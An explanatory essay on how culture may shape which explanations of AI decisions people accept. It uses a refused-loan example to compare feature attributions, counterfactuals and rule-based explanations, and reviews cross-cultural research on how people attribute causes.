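# How culture affects what people accept as an explanation of a machine decision

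## What is an explanation of a machine decision, and what does it mean for one to satisfy?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs, and the study of them. The field exists because banks, employers, insurers and hospitals now act on the outputs of models so complex that even their developers cannot fully follow how an input leads to a result. Computer scientists have devised many ways to explain these decisions to the people they affect. Whether people in different cultures accept the same reasons is a newer question that draws on psychology and law as well as computer science.

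### A refused loan

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan of €10,000. She earns €30,000 a year, owes €12,000 on other loans and has worked for her current employer for eight months. The bank's AI system uses these figures to give her a score of 52 out of 100. The bank lends only at 60 or above, so it refuses, and she asks why.

The bank could reply that the system's output was a "no". Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, use almost this reply as an example of a reason that usually explains nothing, like telling a child "because I said so". They argue that a reason becomes a practical explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question, leaves the person who asked better able to act, and is at least roughly true. Much therefore depends on who is asking. A car is red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, and also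 because the dealer had no other colour left. The first reason explains the colour in a physics lesson, and the second explains it to friends puzzled by an odd purchase.

The applicant could receive at least five kinds of answer.

| Kind of explanation | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The average applicant scores 65. Your income added 3 points, your debts took away 10, and your short time with your employer took away 6. |
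| Counterfactual | If you had owed €4,000 instead of €12,000, and nothing else had been different, you would have got the loan. |
| Similar past case | An earlier customer earned €31,000, owed €11,500 and had been in her job for nine months. She stopped repaying within a year. |
| The bank's rule | Our policy requires a score of 60 from everyone who asks for a loan of this size, because we do not lend money that a customer is unlikely to be able to repay. |
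| Someone responsible | Helen Marsh, head of consumer lending, answers for this decision. Write to her and her team will look at your application again. |

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the result. Here the shares add up exactly (65 + 3 − 10 − 6 = 52), but with more complex models the software has to estimate them. People who see such a list can end up disputing the weights. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed people in the UK several styles of explanation. One participant accepted that existing debts were relevant to a loan but thought the "minus 7" for them was out of proportion.

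*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the counterfactual to the field. Its example was also a refused loan, for an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have succeeded on £45,000. Let f be the scoring model, x the applicant's figures and t the pass mark, so that f(x) < t. A counterfactual is another set of figures x′, as close to x as possible, for which f(x′) ≥ t. There may be many such sets. In the invented case, the system subtracts a point for every €1,000 of debt and adds half a point for every month with the employer, so 24 months in the job instead of eight would also have brought the applicant to 60. Philosophers have no agreed measure of which change is the smallest, and someone at the bank has to decide whether to tell her about paying off debt or about waiting.

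A counterfactual can also be correct but misleading. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an example from a model trained on German credit records. The change the counterfactual recommends secures the loan only if the applicant opens no checking account and keeps more than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. An applicant who sees only the counterfactual cannot know about these conditions.

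Similar past cases come from the records on which the bank trained its model. Some of the 19 people Binns and colleagues interviewed objected to such cases, because one person's failure to perform does not show that the next person will fail. The rule and the responsible person come from the organisation around the model and have little to do with its mathematics. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists six types of explanation. One of them, the "responsibility explanation", covers who is accountable for the system and whom to contact for a human review. The regulator accepts a role or a team, so the bank could leave out Helen Marsh's name.

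These answers differ in whether they cite something inside or outside the system. Feature attribution is internalist because it cites the system's decision parameters. Citing the rule or the responsible person is externalist because it appeals to policy, roles and obligations. Counterfactuals are harder to classify. Wachter and colleagues recommend them because they describe how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without revealing the model's internal workings, but those facts matter only because of how the model weighs them.

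### Four things an explanation may achieve

**Satisfaction** is a person's own judgment that an explanation is adequate. The applicant may feel that the bank's letter has answered her question even if the letter is false or of no use to her.

**Understanding** depends on what she can now work out. Psychologists call a person's picture of how a system behaves a mental model, and they can test it by asking for predictions. For example, would the system lend to the applicant's brother, who earns the same, owes nothing and started work last month? If she predicts the outcome correctly for him and for others, she has understood something about the system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers the hypothesis that good and satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. These links don't always hold.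 *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested 189 people in the United States, who found empty explanations as satisfying as informative ones but made better decisions with the informative ones.

**Appropriate reliance** means following a system when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. It concerns the loan officer more than the applicant, who has no advice to follow or reject. In Cau and Spano's *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people acted as loan officers and accepted or rejected eight loan requests, most of them with help from an AI system. An officer who accepts wrong advice over-relies, and one who rejects correct advice under-relies. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that asking people how much they trust a system cannot detect either mistake,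 because a person can trust a system highly without checking any of its advice, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Researchers have to compare each decision with the correct answer, and measure separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no measurable change. An overall average would have shown an improvement even though participants caught no more of the system's errors.

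**The ability to contest the decision** is the aim closest to the law. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person information that is a sufficient basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. The paper distinguishes this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time, and from justification, which concerns whether the bank should be using the model at all. An applicant who contests a refusal maintains that the bank was wrong about her, rather than accepting the refusal and planning for next time.

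Suppose the bank has recorded the wrong starting date and she has actually been in her job for two years. Her correct score is 60, and she should get the loan. The counterfactual in the table would lead her to pay back €8,000 without revealing the mistake. The feature attribution would reveal it, because it includes her short time with her employer. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) lists this kind of wrong information among the grounds for contesting a decision, and Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find it. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. She would still need somebody to complain to, which only the last of the five answers provides.

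### How researchers measure satisfaction

Mostly they ask. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale of Hoffman and colleagues consists of eight statements, each with five possible answers from "I agree strongly" (5) to "I disagree strongly" (1). Researchers put the name of their own system in the brackets. Four of the statements read:

- "From the explanation, I understand how the [system] works."
- "This explanation of how the [system] works has sufficient detail."
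- "This explanation of how the [system] works is useful to my goals."
- "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the [system]."

The last two measure only what people believe about themselves, not usefulness or appropriate reliance. An officer can strongly agree that she knows when to trust the system and still accept its mistakes.

To develop the scale, Hoffman and colleagues took nine draft statements to a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and asked 35 people there whether each was essential to measuring satisfaction. They dropped one, about irrelevant details, which many respondents found confusing. Eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute then rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. Experts had written some of these to be good, and Hoffman's team had written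 others to be bad. The good ones scored well above the bad ones, although with so few raters the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A journal version of the measures followed in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). The scale is still in use, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave a reworded version to all its participants.

None of that testing compared cultures, and the wording matters for anyone who wants to compare them. Six of the eight statements are about how the software works. An applicant who cares mainly about whether the bank applied its rule fairly, or about who will answer for the refusal, has almost nowhere on the form to say so. Translation is another difficulty. When Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated a different scale of explanation quality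 into Italian, they had to remove one of its ten questions because it failed their check of content validity, which tests whether a question belongs in the measure.

Satisfaction is also hard to tell apart from general approval. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated counterfactuals in 30 scenarios. The ones that satisfied them also seemed to them feasible, consistent, complete, trustworthy, and neither too simple nor too complex. Most of the ratings rose and fell together across scenarios.

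People may judge an explanation differently when they can compare it with others. Binns and colleagues asked people in the UK how just they found various automated decisions. Among 325 participants who each saw a single style of explanation, or none, the style made little difference to the answers because differences between the scenarios had a much larger effect. Style did affect the answers of 65 others, who saw four styles side by side. Someone who has read only one kind of letter from a bank may have no strong view of it until another kind arrives. A study that shows people in two countries only one explanation and finds no difference between the countries may therefore have missed a real difference.

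### Culture, country and WEIRD samples

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) define culture as the set of attitudes, values, beliefs and behaviours that a group shares and passes on from one generation to the next. Culture is hard to measure. The best-known attempt is a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which originally had 126 questions on topics such as how far people put the individual before the group and how they regard differences of power. That is too long for most user studies (studies in which people see explanations of AI outputs and researchers measure their responses), and critics say the theory behind it overgeneralises.

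So researchers generally record the country and treat it as the culture. Peters and Carman did the same in their review of the field, because country or region was usually the only indication of culture in a published study. An analysis they cite gives this practice some support, because other groupings, including ethnicity, added very little to what nationality already explained.

Using country to stand for culture treats everyone inside a border as alike. A civil servant in Delhi and a tenant farmer in Bihar are both "India" in the data, and a sample of "US users" may include people who grew up in Guangzhou or Lima. Countries also differ in their banks, courts, schools and consumer law, so a difference between two national averages need not come from shared values. Peters and Carman advise researchers to ask separately about nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language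 and the relevant part of Hofstede's questionnaire, and then test which best predicts how people respond to an explanation.

WEIRD, a coarser label that groups whole countries, stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Psychologists coined it for the societies their field samples most often. About 12% of the world's people live in such societies, yet most XAI user studies that report where their participants came from sampled only people from them. The label describes each society as a whole, and many people in WEIRD countries are neither rich nor well educated.

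Suppose the bank operates in two countries and sends the same feature attribution to two applicants with the same figures. One gives it an average of 4.3 on the satisfaction scale and the other 3.1. Culture might be the reason, if the second applicant grew up expecting people to explain a decision by citing rules and duties and finds a list of points irrelevant. But she may have had less schooling and little practice with scores and averages. The translator may have chosen a stronger word for "satisfying" than the English one. Or the applicant may have learned that banks in her country make exceptions for the well connected, in which case no account of the scoring will persuade her that the score decided anything. The question is whether the same explanation of the same decision satisfies people to different degrees because of their culture or because of something that tends to vary with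 it, such as schooling, language or trust in institutions.

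## Do people in different cultures explain events differently?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested the claim that Westerners look for the causes of behaviour inside the person, while East Asians give more weight to the situation. *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* cites as evidence an experiment in which Chinese participants considered a medicine mix-up at a children's hospital. They tended to point to the clinic, which had failed to check the medicine or supervise its staff, whereas many people would say that somebody in the pharmacy was careless. The evidence for the claim comes from explanations of murders, sports results, swimming fish and floating balls, and none of it concerns decisions by machines.

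Psychologists call an explanation of behaviour an attribution. Dispositional attributions are internalist because they cite lasting traits, such as carelessness or kindness. Situational attributions are externalist because they cite roles, rules, pressures or circumstances. In early studies, Western participants tended to cite traits even when the situation plainly mattered. Psychologists named this tendency the fundamental attribution error and for a time assumed that everybody shared it.

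Cultures could differ in the causes people name when asked why something happened, in what they notice about an event, or in the reasons they accept from someone else. Evidence for one of these differences is not evidence for the others. The bank's customer took no part in the decision, so she mainly has to accept or reject the reason in the letter.

### The causes people name

In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Hindus in India explained other people's actions. The Americans mostly cited traits such as recklessness or kindness, while the Hindus explained similar acts by social roles, obligations and physical surroundings, according to the summary of her results in *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001). Miller also questioned children. The gap was small among the youngest and widened with age, which suggests that people learn these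 ways of explaining from those around them.

*Culture and Cause* (Morris and Peng, 1994) compared newspaper reports of two murder cases in the United States. English-language reports focused on the killers' dispositions, while Chinese-language reports said more about their circumstances. Other researchers found a similar difference in sports editorials. Writers in Hong Kong explained results by the context of the game, while American writers favored the qualities of individual players. These explanations have the advantage that no experimenter prompted them, but journalists write what they think their readers want, and a few newspapers are a small sample of two cultures.

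This difference has held up better in retesting than much of the related research. In *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, Cao, Carstensen and colleagues (2024) gave adults in both countries a set of tasks from earlier studies, including one that asked them to explain a crime story. Only five of the tasks produced a robust difference in the expected direction, but Chinese participants were again more likely than Americans to explain behaviour by the situation.

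In *Cognitive diversity in context*, a related team, Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024), analysed the answers of 225 children aged 3 to 12, whom they tested by video call. In one story, two characters jump into a pool but refuse to play on a bicycle. The experimenter asked why each had refused and suggested either that she is the kind of person who gets scared or that the bicycle is dangerous, which is the situational answer. The Chinese children gave an average of 0.82 situational answers and the American children 0.58. In both countries older children gave more of them, whereas Miller had found that Americans and Indians became less alike with age. Because the experimenter suggested both answers, the children were doing something between naming a cause and accepting one.

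The pattern extends to some events without people in them. Morris and Peng showed American and Chinese students cartoons of a fish swimming among other fish. The Chinese students were more likely than the Americans to think something outside the fish caused its movement, and less likely to think something inside it did. Morris and Peng found no such difference for physical events.

Peng and Nisbett later found a difference, but only when the physical cause was hard to see. When puzzling events seemed to involve water, air or magnetism, Chinese participants referred more often to the surroundings, saying for example that a ball was more buoyant than the water. The two groups gave almost identical explanations for levers and colliding billiard balls. Culture seems to make little difference to how people explain an event when everyone can see how one thing pushes another.

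### What people notice

Nisbett and colleagues trace these differences to attention. In what they call analytic thought, people separate an object from its surroundings, categorize it by its properties, and explain it by rules about that category. In holistic thought, people attend to the whole scene and explain events by the relations between an object and its surroundings. They find the same contrast in antiquity. Aristotle held that a stone falls because it has the property of "gravity" and that wood floats because it has "levity", while Chinese scholars knew about magnetism and correctly explained the tides. They theorize that people in societies with close mutual obligations learn to attend to relationships, and that people look for causes in whatever they attend to.

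Several experiments support the claim about attention. One team asked people to judge when a rod inside a frame was upright, and the position of the frame misled East Asians more than Americans. Another team showed people words to remember, some of them printed over pictures of social scenes such as a market. Chinese participants recalled more of the words that had come with a picture, but the pictures made no difference for Americans.

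More recent results are weaker or in the opposite direction. When Carstensen and colleagues asked children to describe pictures from memory, the American children began with the main object 86% of the time and the Chinese children 81%, a small difference in the predicted direction. Oishi, Jaswal and colleagues, in *Cultural Variations in Global Versus Local Processing*, tested whether people respond more to an overall pattern or to its parts. Japanese students were less oriented to the whole than Americans or Argentines, the reverse of what a simple version of the holistic theory would predict. A nationally representative sample of 1,843 Japanese and American adults gave the same result. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?* reports a replication with a much larger sample than the original studies. It describes the earlier evidence as inconsistent and notes that few of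 the earlier findings had been repeated.

The link between attention and explanation is also less certain than the theory requires. Nisbett and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that people attribute causes to the things they attend to. If so, the people who feel most connected to others should also think most holistically. Na and colleagues (2010) tested this with ten measures of how independent or interdependent people are and ten of cognitive style. Carstensen and colleagues report that Na's team found little evidence that consistent differences between individuals explain the differences between groups. Two countries can therefore differ on average in both what people notice and how they explain events, although neither predicts the other for any one person.

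### The reasons people accept

Morris and Peng also took 9 personal and 19 situational causes from the press reports and asked American and Chinese physics graduate students in the United States how much each had contributed to the killings. The American students gave more weight to the personal causes than the Chinese students did, and less to the situational ones. Of all the classic experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether people accept an explanation, but it failed to replicate in Taiwan.

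The Taiwanese study, *華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？* (連, 朱 and colleagues, 2006), examined whether Chinese people lack the attribution errors found in the West. 88 students at National Taiwan University were given adapted versions of the two stories and the 28 causes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the personal causes at about 4.1 on average and the situational causes at about 3.8, leaning the same way as Morris and Peng's Americans.

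連 and colleagues suggest that the original study's results might be misleading because its Chinese participants were studying abroad. Newcomers with little money and an unfamiliar language may notice the pressures on other people because they feel those pressures themselves.

The two stories also differed in more than the killer's nationality. In one, a Chinese physics student who had lost a prize nomination to a fellow student shot his supervisor and several others. In the other, an American postal worker shot the boss who had dismissed him. His colleagues disliked the boss too, and other postal workers had committed similar attacks. The Taiwanese team therefore added versions in which the student was American and the postal worker Taiwanese. Personal causes scored 4.56 for the student and 3.61 for the postal worker, and the killer's nationality made no reliable difference to those scores.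 The content of the stories alone could therefore have produced the result that led Morris and Peng to conclude that Americans, unlike Chinese people, judge the character of foreigners more harshly.

Even the division into personal and situational causes partly reflected the researchers' own judgment. When half of the Taiwanese students sorted the causes themselves, more than 70% of them classed three of the "situational" causes as personal.

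The paper also questions the reasoning behind the original prediction. Sensitivity to context can lead to a judgment about character, because situations can hold people back as well as push them. Losing a job may push a man towards violence, but the duty to respect a teacher or a superior, which is strong in a Confucian society, holds him back. Someone who is alert to the situation will notice both. If the man kills his teacher anyway, an observer who feels the force of that duty may conclude that there was something very wrong with him.

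An experiment with Koreans and Americans fits this argument. Participants predicted how many people would lend a stranger bus fare. Koreans predicted more lenders than Americans did when people had plenty of change, and fewer when people had only enough for themselves.

Loyalty also affects which causes people accept. After Taiwan's presidential election of 2000, 連 and colleagues asked 24 supporters and 20 opponents of a defeated candidate, James Soong, to rate possible reasons for his defeat from 0 to 100. On average, opponents rated his personal qualities at 69 and the circumstances at 40, while supporters rated them at 58 and 50. The participants were all students at one university, and the study covered only one event.

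Another kind of experiment tests whether people accept an external reason for someone's behaviour. In 1967, Jones and Harris had people read a student's essay in favour of Castro's Cuba and told them that an exam had required the student to take that side. The requirement fully explains the essay, so readers should infer nothing about the student's opinions from the essay. They still judged the student to be more pro-Castro than a writer who had to argue the opposite. When Choi and Nisbett repeated the experiment decades later, Koreans made the same mistake as Americans. The groups differed only when participants first had to write such an essay themselves. Koreans then drew much weaker conclusions about the other writer's views, while Americans drew conclusions as strong as before.

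In one experiment that 連 and colleagues cite, Japanese and American readers judged the writer similarly when the essay was long and persuasive, but Japanese readers were more reluctant than Americans to judge the writer when it was short and weak. In another, students in Taiwan and Hong Kong did not differ significantly from Americans in how readily they inferred a person's attitudes and abilities from that person's behavior.

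*Causal Attribution Across Cultures* (Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan, 1999) draws a more modest conclusion from such findings than the popular claim. Explaining people's behavior by their dispositions is common across cultures, including in East Asia. East Asians differ mainly in believing more strongly that context matters and in seeing dispositions as easier to change. They avoid the attribution error more often than Westerners when something makes the situation's constraints stand out. An externalist reason may therefore need some emphasis to persuade anyone, though East Asians may need less emphasis than Americans.

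People also differ in how much they think an explanation should include. Choi, Dalal and Kim-Prieto gave participants a detective story with a long list of facts and asked which ones were irrelevant to solving the case. Koreans dismissed far fewer facts than European Americans, and Asian Americans came in between. Peters and Carman cite a 2014 study by Klein and colleagues in which East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did. A short explanation may therefore seem incomplete to people in some cultures.

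Allowing for many causes can make an outcome too easy to explain. Choi and Nisbett told people about a kind and religious young man, late to deliver a sermon, who passes someone asking for help. Koreans and Americans who did not know how the story ended both put the chance that he would stop at about 80%. Others were told that he had walked past and were asked what chance they would have given beforehand. The Americans still said about 80% and were very surprised by what he did, while the Koreans said about 50% and were not very surprised. Nisbett and colleagues suspect that people who can always find a factor to account for what happened are less likely to notice that their picture of the world was wrong.

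People may also accept the same cause but use it differently in their judgments. Several studies have found that East Asians blame and punish wrongdoers at least as severely as Westerners do, although a tendency to see more situational causes would be expected to make them blame less. According to Park, Vepachedu and colleagues (2025), in *Not That Important Why You Did It*, causes count for less in East Asians' verdicts.

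In one of the experiments, 91 European American and 76 East Asian American students read about misdeeds such as stealing a cousin's credit card. On seven-point scales, they rated how much blame each person deserved, and then whether the person or the situation had mainly caused the act. Each additional point towards "mostly by the person" was associated with 0.38 more points of blame among the European Americans and 0.23 more among the East Asian Americans. In two further studies, the punishments people chose for crimes followed the same pattern.

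These participants lived in the United States, so the results may not hold in Asia. Park and colleagues also cite earlier research in which Chinese participants judging an offender cared more than Americans about how far the act disturbed social harmony. A full account of why somebody acted may leave out what people who judge this way most want to know.

### "Individualist" and "collectivist"

Most of these researchers explain their results by distinguishing individualist from collectivist cultures. People in individualist cultures see the self mainly as independent of others, so they look for causes within the person, while people in collectivist cultures see the self as bound up with others and look for causes in relationships and duties.

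The labels "individualist" and "collectivist" fit the countries badly. Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier found in a 2002 meta-analysis of many questionnaire studies that Americans of European descent were more individualist and less collectivist than other groups overall, but no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. Yet much of the evidence that "collectivists" explain behaviour by the situation comes from Korean participants. In the comparison of American, Taiwanese and Hong Kong students, how individualist or collectivist a person's values were was also unrelated to how that person explained behaviour.

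At the end of the session, Carstensen and colleagues let each child choose one of five dinosaur stickers, four in one colour and one in another. 76% of the Chinese children chose the odd one, compared with 61% of the American children. We would not expect this from the cultural labels, by which Americans are supposed to like standing out. It also differs from an earlier experiment with coloured pens, in which American adults chose the rare colour more often than East Asians did.

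Dividing causes into internal and external can also hide what people disagree about. *Growth mindset and academic outcomes* asked American and Chinese students to rate whether achievement comes from ability or effort, on a scale from 1 (ability) to 7 (effort). For success at school, the Chinese students averaged 5.53 and the Americans 4.85, which fits the common belief that Chinese families prize hard work. For expert-level success, the Chinese students leaned more toward ability than the Americans did, averaging 2.55 against 3.44. Ability and effort are both internal causes, so a study that counted only internal and external causes would have recorded no difference.

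In *Causal beliefs and behavioural self-evaluation in cardiac rehabilitation* (2026), heart patients rated how far genes and lifestyle had caused their condition. On average, American patients attributed 55% to genes and 42% to lifestyle, while Japanese patients attributed 29% to genes and 64% to lifestyle. These differences may reflect what the patients' doctors had told them or how the two groups had actually lived.

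The way a person explains things can also change over short periods. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* describes an experiment in priming, which means bringing an idea to mind before a task. Participants explained behaviour more by circumstances and other people after reminders of Chinese culture, and more by personality and motives after reminders of American culture. People familiar with two cultures may have two ways of explaining things and use one or the other depending on the situation.

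It is doubtful whether independence and interdependence drive the shift. *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity does not affect culturally variable psychological processes* reports in its title that encouraging either one had no effect on psychological processes that vary by culture. Reminders of a whole culture also bring to mind other things, such as its language, stories and idea of good manners.

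Researchers have studied variation within countries less than variation between them. *Developing a Cultural Theory of Mind* describes differences within the United States in how people explain behaviour. International comparisons can add little on these differences because so many of their participants are university students. Carstensen and colleagues first recruited through parents at large universities in both countries, and other families then joined by referral. Such a sample helps researchers compare similar families, but it cannot reveal differences of class or region.

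### Beyond East Asia and North America

Nearly all of these studies compare the United States with China, Korea or Japan. Lillard, a psychologist who studies how children understand minds, argued that her colleagues' account of everyday explanation is based mainly on the experience of European Americans. Studies of East Asian students add a second group, but they are limited evidence for a "non-Western" way of explaining. Bender and Beller, who work on causal thinking, wrote that researchers had addressed the role of culture in it "astonishingly rarely".

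Besides Miller's work in India, Peters and Carman list a study in which Saudi participants also favoured external causes. They also cite surveys in which Filipino and Mexican participants, among others, agreed more strongly than Westerners that roles and duties describe a person better than traits do. These surveys measure people's stated beliefs about people in general, and the essay experiments show that such beliefs do not always determine how people judge a particular case.

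Researchers who study other cultures often still rely on comparisons between Americans and East Asians. *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany* compares Tonga with Germany, but its expectations about attribution come largely from those comparisons. Tonga may well differ from Germany in ways that nobody would think to look for after reading about Americans and East Asians.

The anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey, whom Peters and Carman quote, reported in 2008 that many people in Pacific societies are expected to "refrain from speculating (at least publicly)" about what others may be thinking. Saying that a neighbour acted out of envy would be an ordinary explanation in many places, but in these societies it could be an intrusion. People there may still think a great deal about other minds privately. If researchers ask them why the neighbour did it and count the beliefs and wishes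 they mention, the total will depend on manners as well as on how people think.

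## Do these differences carry over from explaining people to explaining machines?

Peters and Carman argue that they probably do, and that common AI explanations may therefore suit Western users better than others. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most explanations that AI systems give to lay users are internalist.
2. People in collectivist cultures explain behaviour by external causes more often than people in individualist cultures do.
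3. People judge explanations of machines as they judge explanations of people.
4. Internalist explanations may therefore satisfy users in collectivist cultures less.

Peters and Carman exempt programmers, who need to see a system's internals to repair it. Like the researchers they criticise, Peters and Carman assume that people judge machines as they judge people. Many of those researchers recommend explaining AI systems to lay users in terms of states that resemble beliefs and desires, because such explanations are short, easy to understand and what people expect. Peters and Carman object that none of the papers they cite for this view considered whether people in all cultures use and accept such explanations.

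### The refusal in two forms

Peters and Carman took four explanations from published user studies and wrote an externalist counterpart to each. One explanation, from a program that recommends exercises, read "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Its counterpart leaves out what Wiski thinks and gives as the reason that the exercise matched most other users at that level. The other counterparts refer to the system's task or to rules of classification. The bank could write similar pairs of explanations for refusing the €10,000 loan.

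| What the externalist version cites | Internalist version | Externalist version |
|---|---|---|
| A task | The system is confident that you would not repay, based on past customers it considers similar to you. | The system predicts that you would not repay, because its task is to find the most likely result from past customers similar to you. |
| A rule | The system thinks you are too great a risk, because of your debts and your short time with your employer. | The system refused you because the bank's rules require a score of 60, and an applicant with your debts and time in work scores 52. |
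| Other people | The system thinks a loan of €10,000 is too large for someone in your position. | For most past customers in your position, a loan of €10,000 was too large. |

The versions that cite a task or other people give the applicant little information that the matching internalist versions don't. They replace a mental verb such as "thinks" with a mention of the task or of past customers, but don't explain why her debts count so heavily. If applicants in Seoul preferred the externalist letters, it might be because they value the reference to roles and rules, or only because they dislike reading that a computer program thinks. To tell these reasons apart, an experimenter would also need a version with neither the mental verbs nor the rules.

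Peters and Carman give a medical example in AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024). Their externalist explanation is that a classifier diagnoses flu because the patient has a fever, a sore throat and a headache, and because it was trained on diagnostic criteria. They compare this to explaining that a driver stopped at a traffic light because of the rules of the road. But unlike those rules, which a driver can look up, what the classifier learned from the criteria is stored in its parameters. A doctor could read the explanation as an appeal to medical standards, and an engineer as a description of the software's internals.

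### Is a feature attribution internalist?

Whether most AI explanations are internalist depends on how researchers classify them. Peters and Carman counted an explanation as internalist if it purported to capture the model's internal decision parameters, and gave feature importance as an example. By this rule, nearly nine in ten of the user studies they reviewed focused on internalist explanations. Those studies tested explanations that researchers had chosen, which may differ from the letters banks send.

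Feature attribution only partly fits the rule, because it combines a fact about the applicant with a number from inside the model. For example, she reads that her debts took 10 points off her score.

Most of the cross-cultural experiments instead distinguished an actor's lasting traits from the actor's circumstances. If the scoring system is the actor, the applicant's debts are among the circumstances it responded to. The equivalent of a trait would be something like "this system is strict about debt", which she could infer from the 10 points only if she knew how other lenders treat debts like hers. On this view, a feature attribution explains the decision mostly by circumstances, and the experiments give little reason to expect people in collectivist cultures to dislike it.

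Another approach leads to the opposite classification. The psychologist Bertram Malle holds that people explain intentional actions by the agent's reasons, which are mainly beliefs and desires. A speaker can leave the mental state unstated. "The fridge was empty" explains why somebody went shopping only if that person knew it was empty. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) accordingly counted this sentence as crediting a robot with perception. By the same reasoning, "you owe €12,000" is internalist because it reports something the system took into account.

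This distinction can be hard to apply consistently. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, used "It was close to a usual mealtime" as an example of a robot's belief. A year later, Kopecka and Such classified a nearly identical sentence, "It was a regular meal time", as an explanation that credits the robot with no mental capacity, because it refers to a recurring event. The reliability of a count of internalist explanations therefore depends on the coding rule.

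The classification also depends on who the applicant thinks refused her. If she thinks the model did, the bank's 60-point rule is an outside constraint on the actor, but if she thinks the bank did, using the model as a tool, the rule is the bank's own policy and so is internal to the actor. The Chinese participants who blamed the clinic for the medicine mix-up held the organisation responsible rather than the employee. People who do that might also hold the bank responsible rather than the software, although an experiment about a hospital is weak evidence for this.

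The psychological premise is also weaker here than it looks, because there is stronger evidence that culture affects which causes people name than that it affects which explanations they accept. The applicant could explain her neighbours' behaviour by their circumstances and still be satisfied with an account of how the bank's model works.

### Do people treat a machine as an agent?

People in the UK seem to explain household robots as they explain people, at least in the way they talk. Kopecka and Such showed each of 180 UK residents a picture of one of three robots. One was a Toyota machine with a gripping arm, which scores about 10 out of 100 on a database's measure of human likeness. The others were Nao, which scores 46, and Nadine, which scores 97 and looks like a woman. Each participant read about ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give.

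Most of the 1,800 answers referred to mental capacities (64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine). Participants expected each robot to mention what it had noticed, wanted or known. Only four answers referred to a feeling and two to a choice between alternatives. The answers that didn't refer to mental capacities mostly referred to sensors, programming, regular events or a request from the user.

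These results support the premise that people explain machines much as they explain people, with some limits. Kopecka and Such introduced the robots as autonomous helpers that explain themselves, and they acknowledge that this alone could have encouraged participants to treat the robots as having minds. They also contrast their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked people directly whether robots had mental capacities, and participants said yes only if the robot looked human enough. People may therefore describe a machine as if it had a mind but deny that it has one when asked.

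Participants also seem to have cited lasting traits, such as carelessness or kindness, rarely, if at all. Kopecka and Such had no category for such traits, and only 3% of the explanations fell outside their mental and non-mental categories. This may be because participants were writing on the robot's behalf, and people seldom explain their own chores by their character. In Miller's study, however, the Americans cited traits and the Hindus mostly did not. If people rarely explain machines by traits, this best-known difference between cultures can have little effect on those explanations.

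A credit model also lacks Nadine's face and body, and the applicant never sees it do anything. The robots' appearance made only a modest difference (human likeness correlated at 0.18 with explanations that cite mental capacities), so the lack of a body may not matter much. But even the Toyota robot moves around a home and does chores for someone. An applicant who receives a score may picture an agent judging her, a calculation, or a bank employee who has typed her details into a form. We can't tell from the robot results which of these she has in mind.

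### Beliefs and goals

The experiments closest to the one Peters and Carman call for compare belief explanations with goal explanations, both of which are internalist by their definition. A belief explanation cites what an agent takes to be true, and a goal explanation cites what it is trying to achieve. In the loan example, the belief could be "you owe €12,000" and the goal "to avoid lending money that will not be repaid".

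The experiments use software agents designed around these ideas. A belief-desire-intention agent stores its beliefs, its goals and the action it has committed to, and engineers can draw an explanation directly from this record. A typical scoring model has no such record, so a person or another program would have to write the sentence about the bank's goal.

In *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024), Kopecka, Such and Luck examined preferences between goal and belief explanations in four scenarios, which involved diabetes, a firefighter, pancakes and shopping. People with a more holistic cognitive style tended to prefer goal explanations, while those with a more analytic style tended to prefer belief explanations. Preferences also varied with gender, religious beliefs, level of education, some fields of study and support for political parties.

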